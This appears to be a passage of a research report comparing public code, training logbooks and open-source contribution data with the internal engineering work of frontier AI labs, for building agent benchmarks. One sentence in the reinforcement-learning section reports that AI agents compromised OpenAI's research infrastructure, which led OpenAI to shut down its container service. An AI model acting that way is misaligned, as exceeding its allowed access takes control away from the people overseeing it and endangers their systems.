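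Tasks made from merged pull requests are therefore closer to the work OpenAI's agents mostly did in January than to the work they were increasingly doing by August. Technical help, like OpenAI's debugging test, often starts with finding out whether the fault is in the researcher's script, the shared framework or the machine.

### Code that outsiders can read and run

The grades below are this report's judgement, because neither Epoch nor OpenAI has graded these kinds of work by how well the public can see them. A counterpart is close if outsiders can get the same kind of code, see how people changed it, and test a new change on hardware they can rent cheaply. It is partial if they can get only some of this, or only a written record of the work.

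Lab work on kernels for common NVIDIA GPUs has a close public counterpart. The public attention-kernel libraries FlashInfer and FlashAttention contain code for the same chips that many labs use, and anyone can rent one GPU and time a new version of a kernel. A lab's models may have unusual shapes that need different kernels, but engineers make those kernels faster in much the same way.

Inference-server code also has close counterparts in vLLM and SGLang. Like them, a lab's server has to group requests and manage memory, although outsiders don't know the lab's model designs or the mix of requests it receives. A good public stand-in is particularly useful here because agents often fail at this work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimates agents' unaided success rate at 25% for inference and serving code, compared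 with 79% for monitoring training runs.

An evaluation harness is the software that gives a model test questions, collects its answers and computes a score. Two public harnesses, EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, are also close counterparts to the ones used inside labs. Labs keep many of their questions private, but fixing a fault in how a harness reads answers is nearly the same job in either place.

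Distributed training is harder to grade. Megatron-LM and TorchTitan, a training framework from PyTorch's developers, implement the methods for splitting a model across GPUs. Many bugs in this kind of code, such as adding up results from the wrong set of GPUs, show up on one eight-GPU server. But some faults appear only on thousands of GPUs, where a single slow network link can hold up the whole job. The public counterpart is therefore partial overall, because it is close for faults that show up on one server but poor for those that need thousands of GPUs.

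Reinforcement-learning post-training has a partial public counterpart. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The verl framework and Open Instruct, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), implement this loop. Outsiders mostly lack the labs' own environments, meaning the tasks, graders and isolated computers on which agents work. These environments take a lot of engineering. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions, and reinforcement-learning compute fell sharply while teams reconfigured their workflows. Someone who knew only verl's code would have seen little of that work.

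Data pipelines have a partial public counterpart. Ai2's Dolma toolkit and Hugging Face's DataTrove deduplicate and filter web text, and both organisations have published large datasets made with these tools. A lab's pipeline may also handle licensed material, user data and text written by other models. What the lab chooses to keep depends on that material, and its results from testing different data mixtures are usually confidential.

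Some work on in-house chips has a public counterpart. Google rents out its TPUs, the accelerators it trains its own models on, and publishes software for programming them, so an outsider can give an agent a realistic TPU task, though without Google's internal code and documents. OpenAI's first-party hardware, the subject of its KernelGen 1P test, has no public counterpart.

### What a training logbook adds

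Much of the work of running a large training job never appears in a commit history, because engineers respond to problems by replacing a machine, changing a setting or going back to a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved earlier in training).

The best-known public record of this work is the logbook for OPT-175B, a language model that Meta trained on 992 GPUs. Meta's engineers kept more than 100 pages of notes during the project and later published them. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) summarises about two months of training, during which hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the team took more than 100 machines out of service. When the loss (a measure of the model's prediction errors) shot up and did not come back down, the engineers restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate, which makes each update to the model smaller. They also tried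 a different optimiser, the algorithm that computes those updates, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

Someone with only the final code would not see this sequence of events. The notes show what the engineers knew when they acted, and they include remedies that failed.

Even when a problem ends in a code change, the change may reveal very little about the work behind it. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) recounts how the team training SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, noticed that it was doing worse than expected after a trillion tokens. An older, smaller model had done better at the same stage, so the team compared the two projects and suspected the code that split each layer across GPUs, which the smaller model had not needed. The GPUs all used the same random seed, so parts of the model that should have started with different random values started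 alike. The team fixed this with a tiny edit and restarted training from the beginning. In a benchmark task made from that commit, an agent would have to correct the seed but would skip the difficult part, which was realising that something was wrong and finding out where.

Other logs show how much such projects vary. BigScience, an international collaboration, trained its 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on 384 GPUs and published a chronicle of the run. *BLOOM* (2022) reports one or two GPU failures a week and a single loss spike, from which the model recovered quickly. The BigScience team had to intervene less than Meta's engineers had. A benchmark built from the OPT logbook alone would make large training runs look more consistently chaotic than they are.

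Frontier runs are also much larger than either of these. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, roughly one every three hours. It attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Only three needed significant manual intervention, because software handled the rest. By then, much of the skilled work was evidently building automatic recovery. The OPT notes show less of that work than of people restarting jobs by hand.

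The day-to-day running of a cluster also has a partial public counterpart in AcmeTrace, which Hu and colleagues (2024) released with *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*. It contains six months of job records from a Shanghai AI Laboratory data centre. Researchers can use these records to study how jobs queue and fail, but they can't log in to a broken machine to diagnose the fault.

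Fully open training projects publish more than logbooks. For its OLMo models, Ai2 has released the training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and logs, along with tools for looking up the exact text in a given training batch. If the loss jumps at a certain step, an outsider can read what the model was processing. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes such an inspection, which found long stretches of repeated text in many of the batches where spikes occurred. An agent could attempt the same diagnosis with the same evidence, which makes these releases the best public material for run monitoring.

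One could turn such records into tasks by giving an agent the loss curve and error messages up to the moment when the engineers acted, and asking what to do next. The answers would be hard to grade, because the engineers' response was not necessarily the best one and an agent that proposes something else may be right. Only a rerun would show whether it was. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, testing one proposal for a day on 992 GPUs would cost about $48,000.

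Keeping a public service running is a different job from keeping a training run going, and Epoch lists it separately. The public records of service work are mostly incident reports. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains how overlapping bugs degraded Claude's answers. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to one model. Engineers had trouble finding the cause partly because Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting. Reports like this show what goes wrong, but outsiders lack the traffic and servers to recreate the search for the cause.

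### Decisions, designs and conversations

Marin, an open project that Stanford researchers started, comes closest to publishing the reasoning behind its decisions. Its researchers open a GitHub issue for an experiment, where they state what they want to test and discuss the results. The *Marin 32B Retrospective* (2025) describes how repeated loss spikes threatened their largest run at the time, which remedies they considered and why they gave some up. They tried several that left the model's architecture alone, and when those failed, they changed the architecture partway through training.

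That is a partial counterpart to a lab's decision about which training recipe to scale, but a poor guide to how a lab divides its computing power among competing projects. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure environments because of early evidence about the model's cyber capabilities. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Researchers evidently found other uses for the hardware, but OpenAI published only the totals, so outsiders cannot tell which experiments the researchers chose or rejected.

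Design work is easier to find. Developers of PyTorch and vLLM write public proposals for large changes, and others object to them before anyone writes the code. Research papers also describe ideas but tend to omit the ones that failed. For analysis, outsiders can study real experimental results using the intermediate checkpoints of OLMo or of Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI released for studying how models change during training. Usually, though, someone has already explained those experiments.

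The nearest public equivalent to OpenAI's support channel is an issue tracker, where users of vLLM or PyTorch report problems and maintainers help them. These users are often strangers with different machines, so maintainers spend time finding out what each one is running. Colleagues in a lab share a cluster and can look at each other's jobs, so they may more easily answer questions that would be harder for an outsider.

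The table places these kinds of work under Epoch's headings. The last column gives the main obstacle to a closer match.

| Category | Work | Public counterpart | Grade | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Dividing compute among projects | None | None | Secrecy; leaves no code |
| Decide | Choosing what to scale | Marin's experiment issues | Partial | Leaves no code |
| Design | Specifications and research ideas | PyTorch and vLLM proposals; papers | Partial | Secrecy |
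| Build | Kernels for common GPUs | FlashInfer, FlashAttention | Close | |
| Build | Inference-server code | vLLM, SGLang | Close | |
| Build | Evaluation harnesses | LM Evaluation Harness, Inspect | Close | |
| Build | Distributed training | Megatron-LM, TorchTitan | Partial | Cost |
| Build | Reinforcement-learning post-training | verl, Open Instruct | Partial | Secrecy |
| Build | Data pipelines | Dolma toolkit, DataTrove | Partial | Secrecy |
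| Build | Kernels for Google's TPUs | Google's public TPU software | Partial | Secrecy |
| Build | Kernels for OpenAI's hardware | None | None | Secrecy |
| Run | Monitoring training runs | OLMo logs; OPT and BLOOM records | Partial | Cost |
| Run | Cluster operation and recovery | AcmeTrace; OPT logbook | Partial | Cost |
| Run | Keeping a live service reliable | Incident reports | Partial | Secrecy |
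| Analyse | Interpreting experiments | OLMo and Pythia checkpoints | Partial | Secrecy |
| Communicate | Technical help | vLLM and PyTorch issue trackers | Partial | Leaves no code |

### Why the gaps fall where they do

All the close counterparts are under Build, and all are software that many organisations need and one person can test on a small machine. The match is in the kind of work, regardless of how much of their own code the frontier developers have published.

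Where cost is the obstacle, publishing more code would not help much, because a university with a lab's entire training framework still couldn't run it on 16,000 GPUs. Money could narrow this gap, as public funding did when BLOOM's developers trained it on a French public supercomputer. Benchmark builders can also use cheaper substitutes, such as starting a job on eight GPUs, killing one process and checking whether the agent's recovery code resumes training correctly. This tests the recovery code reasonably well, but it doesn't test whether an agent can find the one faulty machine among thousands when that machine is only slow and hasn't crashed.

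A lab could end its own secrecy whenever it wanted to. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Some companies now release more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how they allocate compute, and it includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Such totals would help show which rows of the table matter most, but nobody could build a task from them, because a task needs the particular data, environment or chip.

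The last obstacle would remain even if a lab opened all its repositories, because people settle many questions in meetings or private messages. The repository would contain the web-text filter, for example, but perhaps not the argument about whether to use GPUs on it. Researchers who took their problems to office hours also got technical help outside the repositories.

Agents now record lab work that used to leave no trace. When a researcher asks an agent why a run has stalled, the transcript includes the question, the agent's search and the answer. OpenAI could sort its agents' work into Epoch's categories only because it had such records, and it has already reused staff requests to test Astra. Labs can therefore build internal evaluations from these records, while outsiders still have only what people choose to post in public.

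## How much of their own training and inference code have frontier developers published?

Frontier developers have published many of the components they use to build models, such as kernels, programming languages and general frameworks, but few whole systems. None seems to have released everything it uses to train and serve a current model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download, has released more than most and has publicly explained why it held some code back.

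The code a developer publishes may be the same code it runs in production, a version missing some features of its internal code, or a simplified version written for outsiders. A task built from a simplified version may leave out whatever made the internal code hard to work on.

### The parts DeepSeek released in 2025

DeepSeek published a series of repositories in the last week of February 2025. Its *open infra index* (2025) describes them as building blocks of the company's online service, "battle-tested in production".

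Several of them are for mixture-of-experts models. Many layers in these models contain a set of smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or part of one) to only a few of them. This saves computation, but the experts need so much memory that developers spread them over many GPUs. A token on one GPU may need experts on several others, so the GPUs must constantly exchange data.

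- DeepEP sends tokens to the GPUs that hold their experts and returns the results. It has one set of kernels for training and for reading prompts, where throughput matters most, and another for writing answers, where delay matters more.
- EPLB spreads the experts' work more evenly, so that GPUs with popular experts don't hold up the rest.
- DeepGEMM multiplies matrices of 8-bit numbers. Its core is only about 300 lines long, and DeepSeek used it to train and run its V3 and R1 models.
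- FlashMLA is an attention kernel for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100.
- DualPipe schedules training when different GPUs hold different layers. It feeds data in from both ends of the model, so that GPUs can compute on some of it while the rest is in transit.
- 3FS is a file system for training data, checkpoints and saved attention results.

In March 2025, *How we optimized vLLM for DeepSeek-R1* (Goin, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) set out a plan for adding DeepSeek's components to vLLM, a public inference server. According to LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind SGLang, another such server, SGLang supported DeepSeek's V4 models on the day of their release in April 2026, using FlashMLA, a newer DeepGEMM kernel and others. A benchmark task built from SGLang can therefore involve a lab's own kernels even if the benchmark's builders never open the lab's repositories.

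A developer's statement about production use may apply to only one version. According to an early description of *Tile Kernels*, another kernel library DeepSeek released in 2026, the company used some of the kernels internally, but they did not represent best practices. A later version, *TileKernels* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), states that DeepSeek has used all of the kernels in internal training and inference. Someone who built a task from an early snapshot and cited the later statement would overstate how close the task was to production code.

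### Why DeepSeek held back its inference engine

Besides kernels, an inference server needs an engine, the software that schedules requests and starts the kernels. In April 2025, DeepSeek considered releasing its whole engine but decided to contribute parts of it to open projects instead, and gave three reasons.

First, the engine's code had diverged from vLLM. It began as a fork, or separate copy, of vLLM that DeepSeek's engineers had made more than a year earlier and adapted heavily to DeepSeek's models. vLLM has to support many models, so its maintainers can't simply accept code that assumes one company's design. They had also kept changing vLLM after the fork, which would have made the two versions harder to merge.

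The second reason was that the engine depended on internal systems, including DeepSeek's cluster management tools. An outsider with the source code would have had to replace those tools before running the engine.

DeepSeek also did not want to maintain a large public project. It described itself as "a small research team focused on developing better models" (quoted in Riley, 2026, *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services*).

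DeepSeek planned instead to turn some features into standalone libraries and share its optimisations with existing projects. It also promised to coordinate with those projects before releasing new models, so that they could support each one from the first day. Digital Watch's *AI firm DeepSeek opens up on model deployment tech* correctly reported that the full source code would stay private. Shapiro's *DeepSeek Open-Sources Custom Inference Engine Built on vLLM* states the opposite in its headline, but the article lists the obstacles and the plan to contribute only parts.

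DeepSeek's reasons are plausible. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on an open-source forum, one commenter had heard the same from other groups and argued that code developed privately and released only at the end is hard for others to use. But DeepSeek gave no measure of how far its engine had diverged from vLLM, such as how much of vLLM's code remained. A company that only wanted to protect a cost advantage could have given the same reasons, and outsiders had no way to check at the time.

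On October 20, 2026, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the engine that serves its V4.1-Flash model. DeepSeek says it first built the engine mainly on vLLM, with ideas from SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM (Park, 2026, *DeepInfer*). Anyone can now partly check this by comparing the code with old versions of vLLM, though changes made since April 2025 would make the result less clear.

DeepSeek published the engine, DeepInfer, despite the divergence, but it supports only one model, on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. According to DeepSeek, dependence on internal systems was still an obstacle to releasing two components. One manages the key-value cache, which stores attention results so that the model need not recompute them for text it has already read. The other balances requests between copies of the model. DeepSeek also left out the code that coordinates separate groups of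 machines for reading prompts and writing answers, though the release includes most of the engine features this requires.

These omissions limit the tasks that outsiders can build. Park found no server in the repository that accepts users' requests, only an interface that takes a batch of prompts and returns the answers. A builder could measure throughput by timing a fixed batch. But to measure time to first token (the delay between a request and the first piece of the answer) under realistic traffic, the builder would first have to write a server, and the result would depend partly on that code.

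DeepSeek described some of what it withheld. For example, it uses 64 to 128 GPUs together to generate answers, and its cache storage holds about 100 pebibytes, roughly as much as 100,000 one-terabyte hard drives. Someone could ask an agent to design such a cache from this description, but outsiders could not run it at that size. *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (Global Times, 2026) quotes the company calling its inference frameworks "fully open-sourced", which overstates the release.

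### What other developers have released

OpenAI's most widely used contribution is Triton, a Python-like language for writing GPU kernels. When OpenAI announced Triton in 2021, it said its researchers were already using the language to write faster kernels. Triton has since become a community project, and PyTorch's compiler uses it to generate kernels. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI keeps a private variant, such as one for its own chips.

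The code that OpenAI published in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models, is much further from production. It includes a simple PyTorch implementation for teaching and a somewhat faster one that uses Triton. OpenAI warns against running either in production and directs users to servers such as vLLM. Readers can learn from the code how the models work, but very little about how OpenAI serves millions of people.

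Google trains its Gemini models with JAX, a public framework for numerical computing, and Pathways, an internal system that coordinates work across many chips. It also publishes MaxText, a JAX codebase for training language models. MaxText is realistic training code that can run on large TPU clusters, but Google presents it as a starting point for others to copy and modify, not as the code behind Gemini.

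Meta created PyTorch and said in 2021 that it was making PyTorch the default framework for all its AI work. It has also published metaseq, the code it used to train OPT-175B, and the OPT logbook contains the engineers' notes from the same run. The run is old, but it is rare for outsiders to have both the code and the notes. Meta's releases of the later Llama models include code for running them. TorchTitan can train models of the same design, but that does not mean Meta used it to train Llama.

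Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has released the serving system Mooncake. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes it as part of a wider release of production-grade engineering by Chinese companies. Mooncake stores key-value caches and moves them between machines, so it covers some of what is missing from DeepInfer. It is useful evidence about that kind of engineering, although DeepSeek's system may be built quite differently.

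Alibaba has published at least two inference engines, RTP-LLM and *DashInfer* (2024). It says that teams across the company, including its shopping sites, use RTP-LLM. DashInfer's documentation covers installation, supported models and features such as reusing the cache when prompts share a beginning. The documentation doesn't show that DashInfer is used in production, so DashInfer is a weaker stand-in unless Alibaba says more about it.

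xAI released the weights of its Grok-1 model in 2024 with a small amount of code for running it. Its engineers chose an inefficient way of computing the expert layers, so that users could check the model's correctness without custom kernels. An agent that made this code faster would be fixing a problem that xAI had introduced on purpose. For Grok 2, released the following year, xAI told users to run the model on SGLang.

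Anthropic appears to have published neither the framework that trains Claude nor the server that runs it. Most of its public code is for other purposes, such as safety testing and studying models' internals. The closest thing to a stand-in task is an old recruitment test for performance engineers, which Anthropic published in January 2026 after its models had become too good at it. Candidates speed up a program for a simulated accelerator, and a grader counts the clock cycles the program takes. Anyone can run the test on a laptop, but it contains none of Anthropic's production code.

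| Developer | Release | Stated use | Public record for building tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | FlashMLA, DeepEP, DeepGEMM | In production | Some changes since February 2025 |
| DeepSeek | DeepInfer | In production, with unpublished parts | Short |
| OpenAI | Triton | By its researchers | Long |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss code | Reference only | Short |
| Google | JAX | To train Gemini | Long |
| Google | MaxText | Starting point for others | Long |
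| Meta | PyTorch | Default framework | Long |
| Meta | metaseq | To train OPT-175B | Some changes, plus the logbook |
| Moonshot | Mooncake | To serve Kimi | Some changes since 2024 |
| Alibaba | RTP-LLM | Across the company | Some changes |
| Alibaba | DashInfer | Not stated | Some changes |
| xAI | Grok-1 code | Simplified example | Very short |
| Anthropic | Recruitment test | Formerly in hiring | None, but it is already a task |

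### Finished code and code with a history

The usual way to build a task requires the code from before and after a fix. If a developer works privately and publishes everything in one commit, often called a code dump, outsiders get only the final version. They can't see which bugs the engineers encountered, how those bugs first appeared or which fixes failed. A project developed in the open has a record of reported problems, proposed changes, reviews and new tests, from which builders can take hundreds of candidate tasks.

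DeepInfer contains a good example of a technique that is hard to see in a code dump. In a simple inference engine, the GPU sits idle while the CPU chooses the next batch of work. *DeepSeek 又一开源重器！深挖 DeepInfer 究竟藏着多少技术狠活？*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, explains how DeepInfer avoids this by having the CPU prepare each batch while the GPU is still running the previous one.

The CPU has to plan with out-of-date information. DeepInfer uses speculative decoding, in which a draft model that takes little compute proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. Suppose a request has 1,000 tokens in its cache and the draft model has proposed three more. While the GPU checks them, the CPU must prepare the next round, even though the request could end up with anywhere from 1,000 to 1,003 tokens. If the CPU uses the old length, the next calculation may read the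 wrong part of the cache. DeepInfer therefore counts the tokens still being processed, reserves enough space for them, and has the GPU correct the lengths after the check. It also delays freeing a finished request's memory, because the GPU may still be using it.

The finished code includes safeguards against these mistakes but doesn't show how anyone discovered they were necessary. Someone at DeepSeek may have spent days tracing a garbled answer to one of the mistakes.

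Builders can still make tasks from finished code by removing something that works, as Ding and colleagues did for some of the tasks in *Φ-Bench*. They could delete the length correction, give an agent examples of the wrong answers, and ask it to find the cause. They would have to write much of the test themselves and make sure the fault appeared reliably. This could produce a hard, realistic debugging task, but the builders would have invented the fault, so a set of such tasks wouldn't show which bugs are common in a lab.

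Performance tasks would work better for some features than others. DeepInfer's method for choosing which draft tokens to check raises throughput by an estimated 4% to 7% at DeepSeek's production load. That gain is valuable to a company whose cluster handles 155 trillion tokens a day, but a grader could easily mistake it for ordinary variation between runs, and it might not appear at all under a lighter load. Another technique nearly halves the computation needed to read prompts, so its effect should be much easier to measure.

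A developer can also release code as a dump and build up a public history later. Good First Issue's *deepseek-ai repositories* lists commits to DeepEP in May 2026 and to DeepGEMM in June, more than a year after their release. DeepSeek was therefore still updating the code, though a single commit may combine weeks of private work. Even PyTorch and JAX have similar gaps in their public histories. Meta's engineers can prepare a PyTorch change inside the company and then export it, and Google runs internal tests on proposed JAX changes. Outsiders may see the full final change but only part of the discussion or testing behind it.

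Most existing tasks come from projects with long public histories, such as vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's Megatron-LM. Some come from verl, which was started by researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. KernelBench, from Stanford researchers, doesn't need PyTorch's history, because it gives a model short PyTorch programs and tests whether the model can write faster kernels that compute the same thing.

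Triton, JAX, MaxText and Mooncake look like the best candidates for more tasks based on real changes, because they have tests and public records of development. DeepEP could provide some too, but many of its problems need several GPUs with fast connections. For now, DeepInfer is better suited to tasks made by removing code. DeepSeek has said it will add inference code for future models to the DeepInfer repository, and if it does so in small, documented changes, the repository will become more useful than it was at release. The gpt-oss and Grok-1 code would make poor stand-ins for production work however the tasks were built.

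### How far to trust the view from released code

The case for relying on these releases is strongest for kernels. When DeepSeek publishes a kernel it runs in production, outsiders can read the code, time it and ask an agent to improve it. No description of an internal evaluation provides that much detail. Public servers can also be as fast as private ones in some conditions. *vLLM Tops the Artificial Analysis Leaderboard*, by vLLM's developers, reports that a deployment of their server ranked first among 12 providers for one Qwen model, using optimisations they had already added to the public code or were about to add. This is good evidence that high speed doesn't require secret software, but it concerns how quickly one user gets an answer, and a lab may care more about the cost of serving everyone.

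Published code is a weaker stand-in for whole systems, because developers don't choose at random what to leave out. They can easily publish code that runs on its own, but they keep code that depends on their own cluster private, as DeepSeek did with its cache manager. Engineers inside the lab have to deal with those dependencies. The releases also include more inference code than training code. DeepSeek has an obvious reason to publish inference code, since other companies can then offer its models cheaply, but commenters in the *DeepSeek-R1* forum thread pointed out that its training data and crucial parts of its training process remained closed. Developers also tend to publish what worked, so a benchmark built from their releases would contain few of the abandoned designs and half-working experiments on which researchers spend much of their time.

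The internal scores that outsiders most want to interpret come from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have released little of the code that trains and serves their leading models. Most of the published production inference code comes from Chinese developers, who work with different models and, in DeepSeek's case, partly with different chips. DeepInfer is therefore much better evidence about engineering at DeepSeek than about the work behind OpenAI's 41 bugs. Some of the problems must be the same, since any lab that serves a large mixture-of-experts model has to keep its GPUs busy and synchronized. But DeepSeek's code can't show how often OpenAI's engineers face those problems or how much of their time goes into other work.

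## Who writes the code in PyTorch, vLLM and other open ML frameworks?

A lab that publishes little of its own code may still employ people who contribute to open projects. If lab engineers write most of the code in open frameworks, that is some reason to expect that code to resemble their work inside the lab. This argument is fairly strong for Meta and PyTorch but much weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose engineers appear to have written very little of the public code.

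### Commits by employer

*Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) counted the commits to all of PyTorch's public repositories up to 2024. Meta's employees made 71% of them, employees of other companies 18%, and everyone else 11%. The last group had the most people, but most contributors without a known employer made only one commit.

Yue and Nagle also give commit counts for individual companies from April 2020 to September 2023. Meta's employees made 52,851 commits, NVIDIA's 4,028, Google's 1,614, Microsoft's 1,473 and OpenAI's 41. Google's commits were only to make PyTorch work with its own TPU chips. Anthropic is not among the 25 companies listed. Meta is therefore the only frontier developer that wrote a large part of PyTorch.

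Meta also takes its production PyTorch code straight from the project's main branch, so the public code is very close to what its engineers use. But because Meta uses PyTorch by default for all its AI work, a Meta employee's commit could be for a system unrelated to language models.

Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects*, put Meta's share at 84%. They looked only at PyTorch's main repository, up to September 2022, and excluded volunteers when calculating each company's share. Excluding non-company contributors from Yue and Nagle's figures raises Meta's share from 71% to 80%, which explains much of the difference. Osborne and colleagues also found that Hugging Face made 91% of company commits to its Transformers library, and that five people made half of the commits.

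Neither study covers vLLM, SGLang, JAX or Megatron-LM. Ant Open Source's *The Community Stories of vLLM and SGLang* (2025) names the main organisations involved in those two inference servers but gives no percentages in its text.

| Project | Main contributors | Data up to |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, all repositories | Meta 71% of commits, other companies 18% | 2024 |
| PyTorch, main repository | Meta 84% of company commits, Quansight 5%, NVIDIA 3% | September 2022 |
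| Transformers | Hugging Face 91% of company commits | September 2022 |
| vLLM | Red Hat and academic researchers; no shares | 2025 |
| SGLang | xAI, Skywork, Oracle, LinkedIn and academic researchers; no shares | 2025 |
| JAX | Google leads the project; no shares | |
| Megatron-LM | NVIDIA leads the project; no shares | |

The percentages are old for projects that change this fast. The PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI* reports 4,415 commits by PyTorch's contributors in the second quarter of 2026 but does not break them down by employer.

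Projects more often publish the total number of contributors and organisations, which is much less useful. *Project Update*, a 2026 talk by Smith, a vLLM maintainer at Red Hat, gives more than 2,000 contributors from over 50 major companies. Collier's *Co-Evolution* gives more than 12,000 contributors from more than 1,300 organisations. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation* page lists 24,680 contributors from 2,603 organisations, and its *vLLM* page lists 5,497 organisations.

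Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as contributing. The Linux Foundation includes people who only report a problem among its contributors. Ant Open Source found that over 10,000 people had taken part in vLLM's discussions, but fewer than 2,000 had submitted a pull request. None of these totals shows how much code lab engineers wrote.

### How researchers identify employers

Git, the software that stores these histories, records a name and an email address with each commit. Researchers assume that someone who commits from an nvidia.com address works for NVIDIA. If the address is personal, they check the contributor's GitHub profile, and they look up the most active contributors by hand. Osborne and colleagues spent up to ten minutes per person.

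Checking contributors' employers by hand makes a large difference. Email addresses alone identified the employers of 37% of PyTorch's contributors and only 9% of Transformers'. Osborne and colleagues compared automatic labels with hand-checked ones and found that the automatic method was right for 84% of PyTorch commits but under 40% of Transformers commits. Email addresses can also easily miss students who use Gmail, so the 3.8% of PyTorch committers with academic addresses in Ecosyste.ms' *pytorch* probably understates universities' share.

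Job changes cause errors too. Yue and Nagle treat anyone ever identified as a Meta employee as working there for the whole period, which overstates Meta's share, though they also miss Meta employees who use personal email addresses and don't list an employer. Ying Sheng, one of SGLang's creators, came from xAI to co-found RadixArk, the start-up that now maintains SGLang. A count based on current profiles would credit RadixArk with any SGLang code Sheng wrote at xAI.

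Even a correctly identified employer may not have funded the work. Quansight, a software consultancy, made the second-most commits to PyTorch's main repository, after Meta, but Meta was paying it to do so. Other contributors use a work account for code they write as a hobby.

Exported changes are harder to trace. Google writes some TensorFlow changes privately and publishes them through a shared account called "A. Unique TensorFlower". Osborne and colleagues excluded 28% of TensorFlow's commits as bot activity, compared with 2% of PyTorch's. If they treated the shared account as a bot, they also excluded work by Google's engineers. A count for JAX, which Google also develops partly in private, could miss engineers' work in the same way.

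NVIDIA moved development of Megatron Core, the main library in Megatron-LM, to GitHub only in December 2025, according to its *Megatron LM* page. Earlier public commits may therefore show when someone copied a change out of the company, rather than who wrote it or when. In July 2024, the public PyTorch repository was still a mirror of Meta's internal one, and only Meta employees could complete a merge, so the person who merged a change was often not its author.

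Many projects also squash pull requests, combining all the commits in a pull request into one, usually under the name of the person who opened it. Colleagues who helped may disappear from the count, and a month's work counts the same as a corrected typo. Counting lines of code gives different results. In TensorFlow, Google had 85% of company commits but only 34% of the lines. However, a long file is not necessarily difficult to write.

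### Who makes the code fast, and what they want

Neither study separates performance-critical code from the rest. In the available examples, that code comes mainly from chip makers, Meta and the projects' own maintainers. Smith credits NVIDIA and Meta with work that let vLLM read prompts at 26,200 tokens per second per GPU. SemiAnalysis' *SGLang* describes work with maintainers from RadixArk, Meta, NVIDIA and AMD to make SGLang faster for agents. One change raised throughput by 27% under heavy load and cut the average time to first token by 36%.

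PyTorch's commit counts are consistent with this. The chip makers on Yue and Nagle's list, which include Google because of its TPUs, made about 7,900 commits, three times as many as the cloud companies.

Chip makers have a reason to do this work because few people will buy an AI chip that runs PyTorch badly. In September 2022, Meta handed PyTorch to a new foundation whose board includes Meta's competitors and suppliers. Yue and Nagle found that participation by other companies then rose by about 25%, and that the increase came from chip makers. They attribute this to chip makers' earlier worry that Meta could drop support for a chip after its maker had paid to add it. Companies that only build products with PyTorch had less to fear, and their participation did not change.

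The foundation also gives board members a vote on strategy and early access to new features, according to Osborne's *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024). These benefits matter most to a company that must have its next chip ready on time.

Cloud companies want customers to rent their machines. Red Hat, which describes itself as a leading commercial contributor to vLLM, sells software for running models. RadixArk is building a commercial platform around SGLang, and Pulse 2.0's *RadixArk Launches With $100 Million In Seed Funding* lists NVIDIA's venture arm and AMD among the company's investors. University researchers want to test and publish ideas. Both vLLM and SGLang grew out of academic papers, and Ant Open Source found that early-career academics were still major contributors to both projects in 2025.

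A frontier developer that only uses these frameworks can keep its improvements to itself. It has a reason to contribute general bug fixes, because otherwise its engineers must reapply them to every new version, and to add support for any model whose weights it releases. It has much less reason to contribute an optimisation that makes its own service cheaper than a competitor's. The public work of lab engineers is therefore probably a poor sample of their work as a whole.

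Many speedups in vLLM and SGLang are meant to make a popular open model run well on a particular chip. A lab that uses the same chip will need some of the same techniques, though it can tune them to its own models and traffic.

### What a lab engineer's name on a commit shows

Ant Open Source lists an OpenAI engineer with 77 pull requests to vLLM and 17 to SGLang. This is good evidence that the engineer knows both servers well. But the listing does not give the date the engineer joined OpenAI, so some or all of the work may have been for a previous employer. Even if the engineer did all of it at OpenAI, the pull requests would not show whether OpenAI uses either server for its main products, or whether its other engineers face similar problems.

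Open-source work may still resemble lab work even if few of its authors are at labs. An NVIDIA engineer and an OpenAI engineer who each speed up attention on the same GPU face the same memory limits. Labs also influence public code that other people write. Hugging Face works privately with model developers, including Meta, so that Transformers supports new open models on release day. A Hugging Face commit may therefore contain knowledge from a lab.

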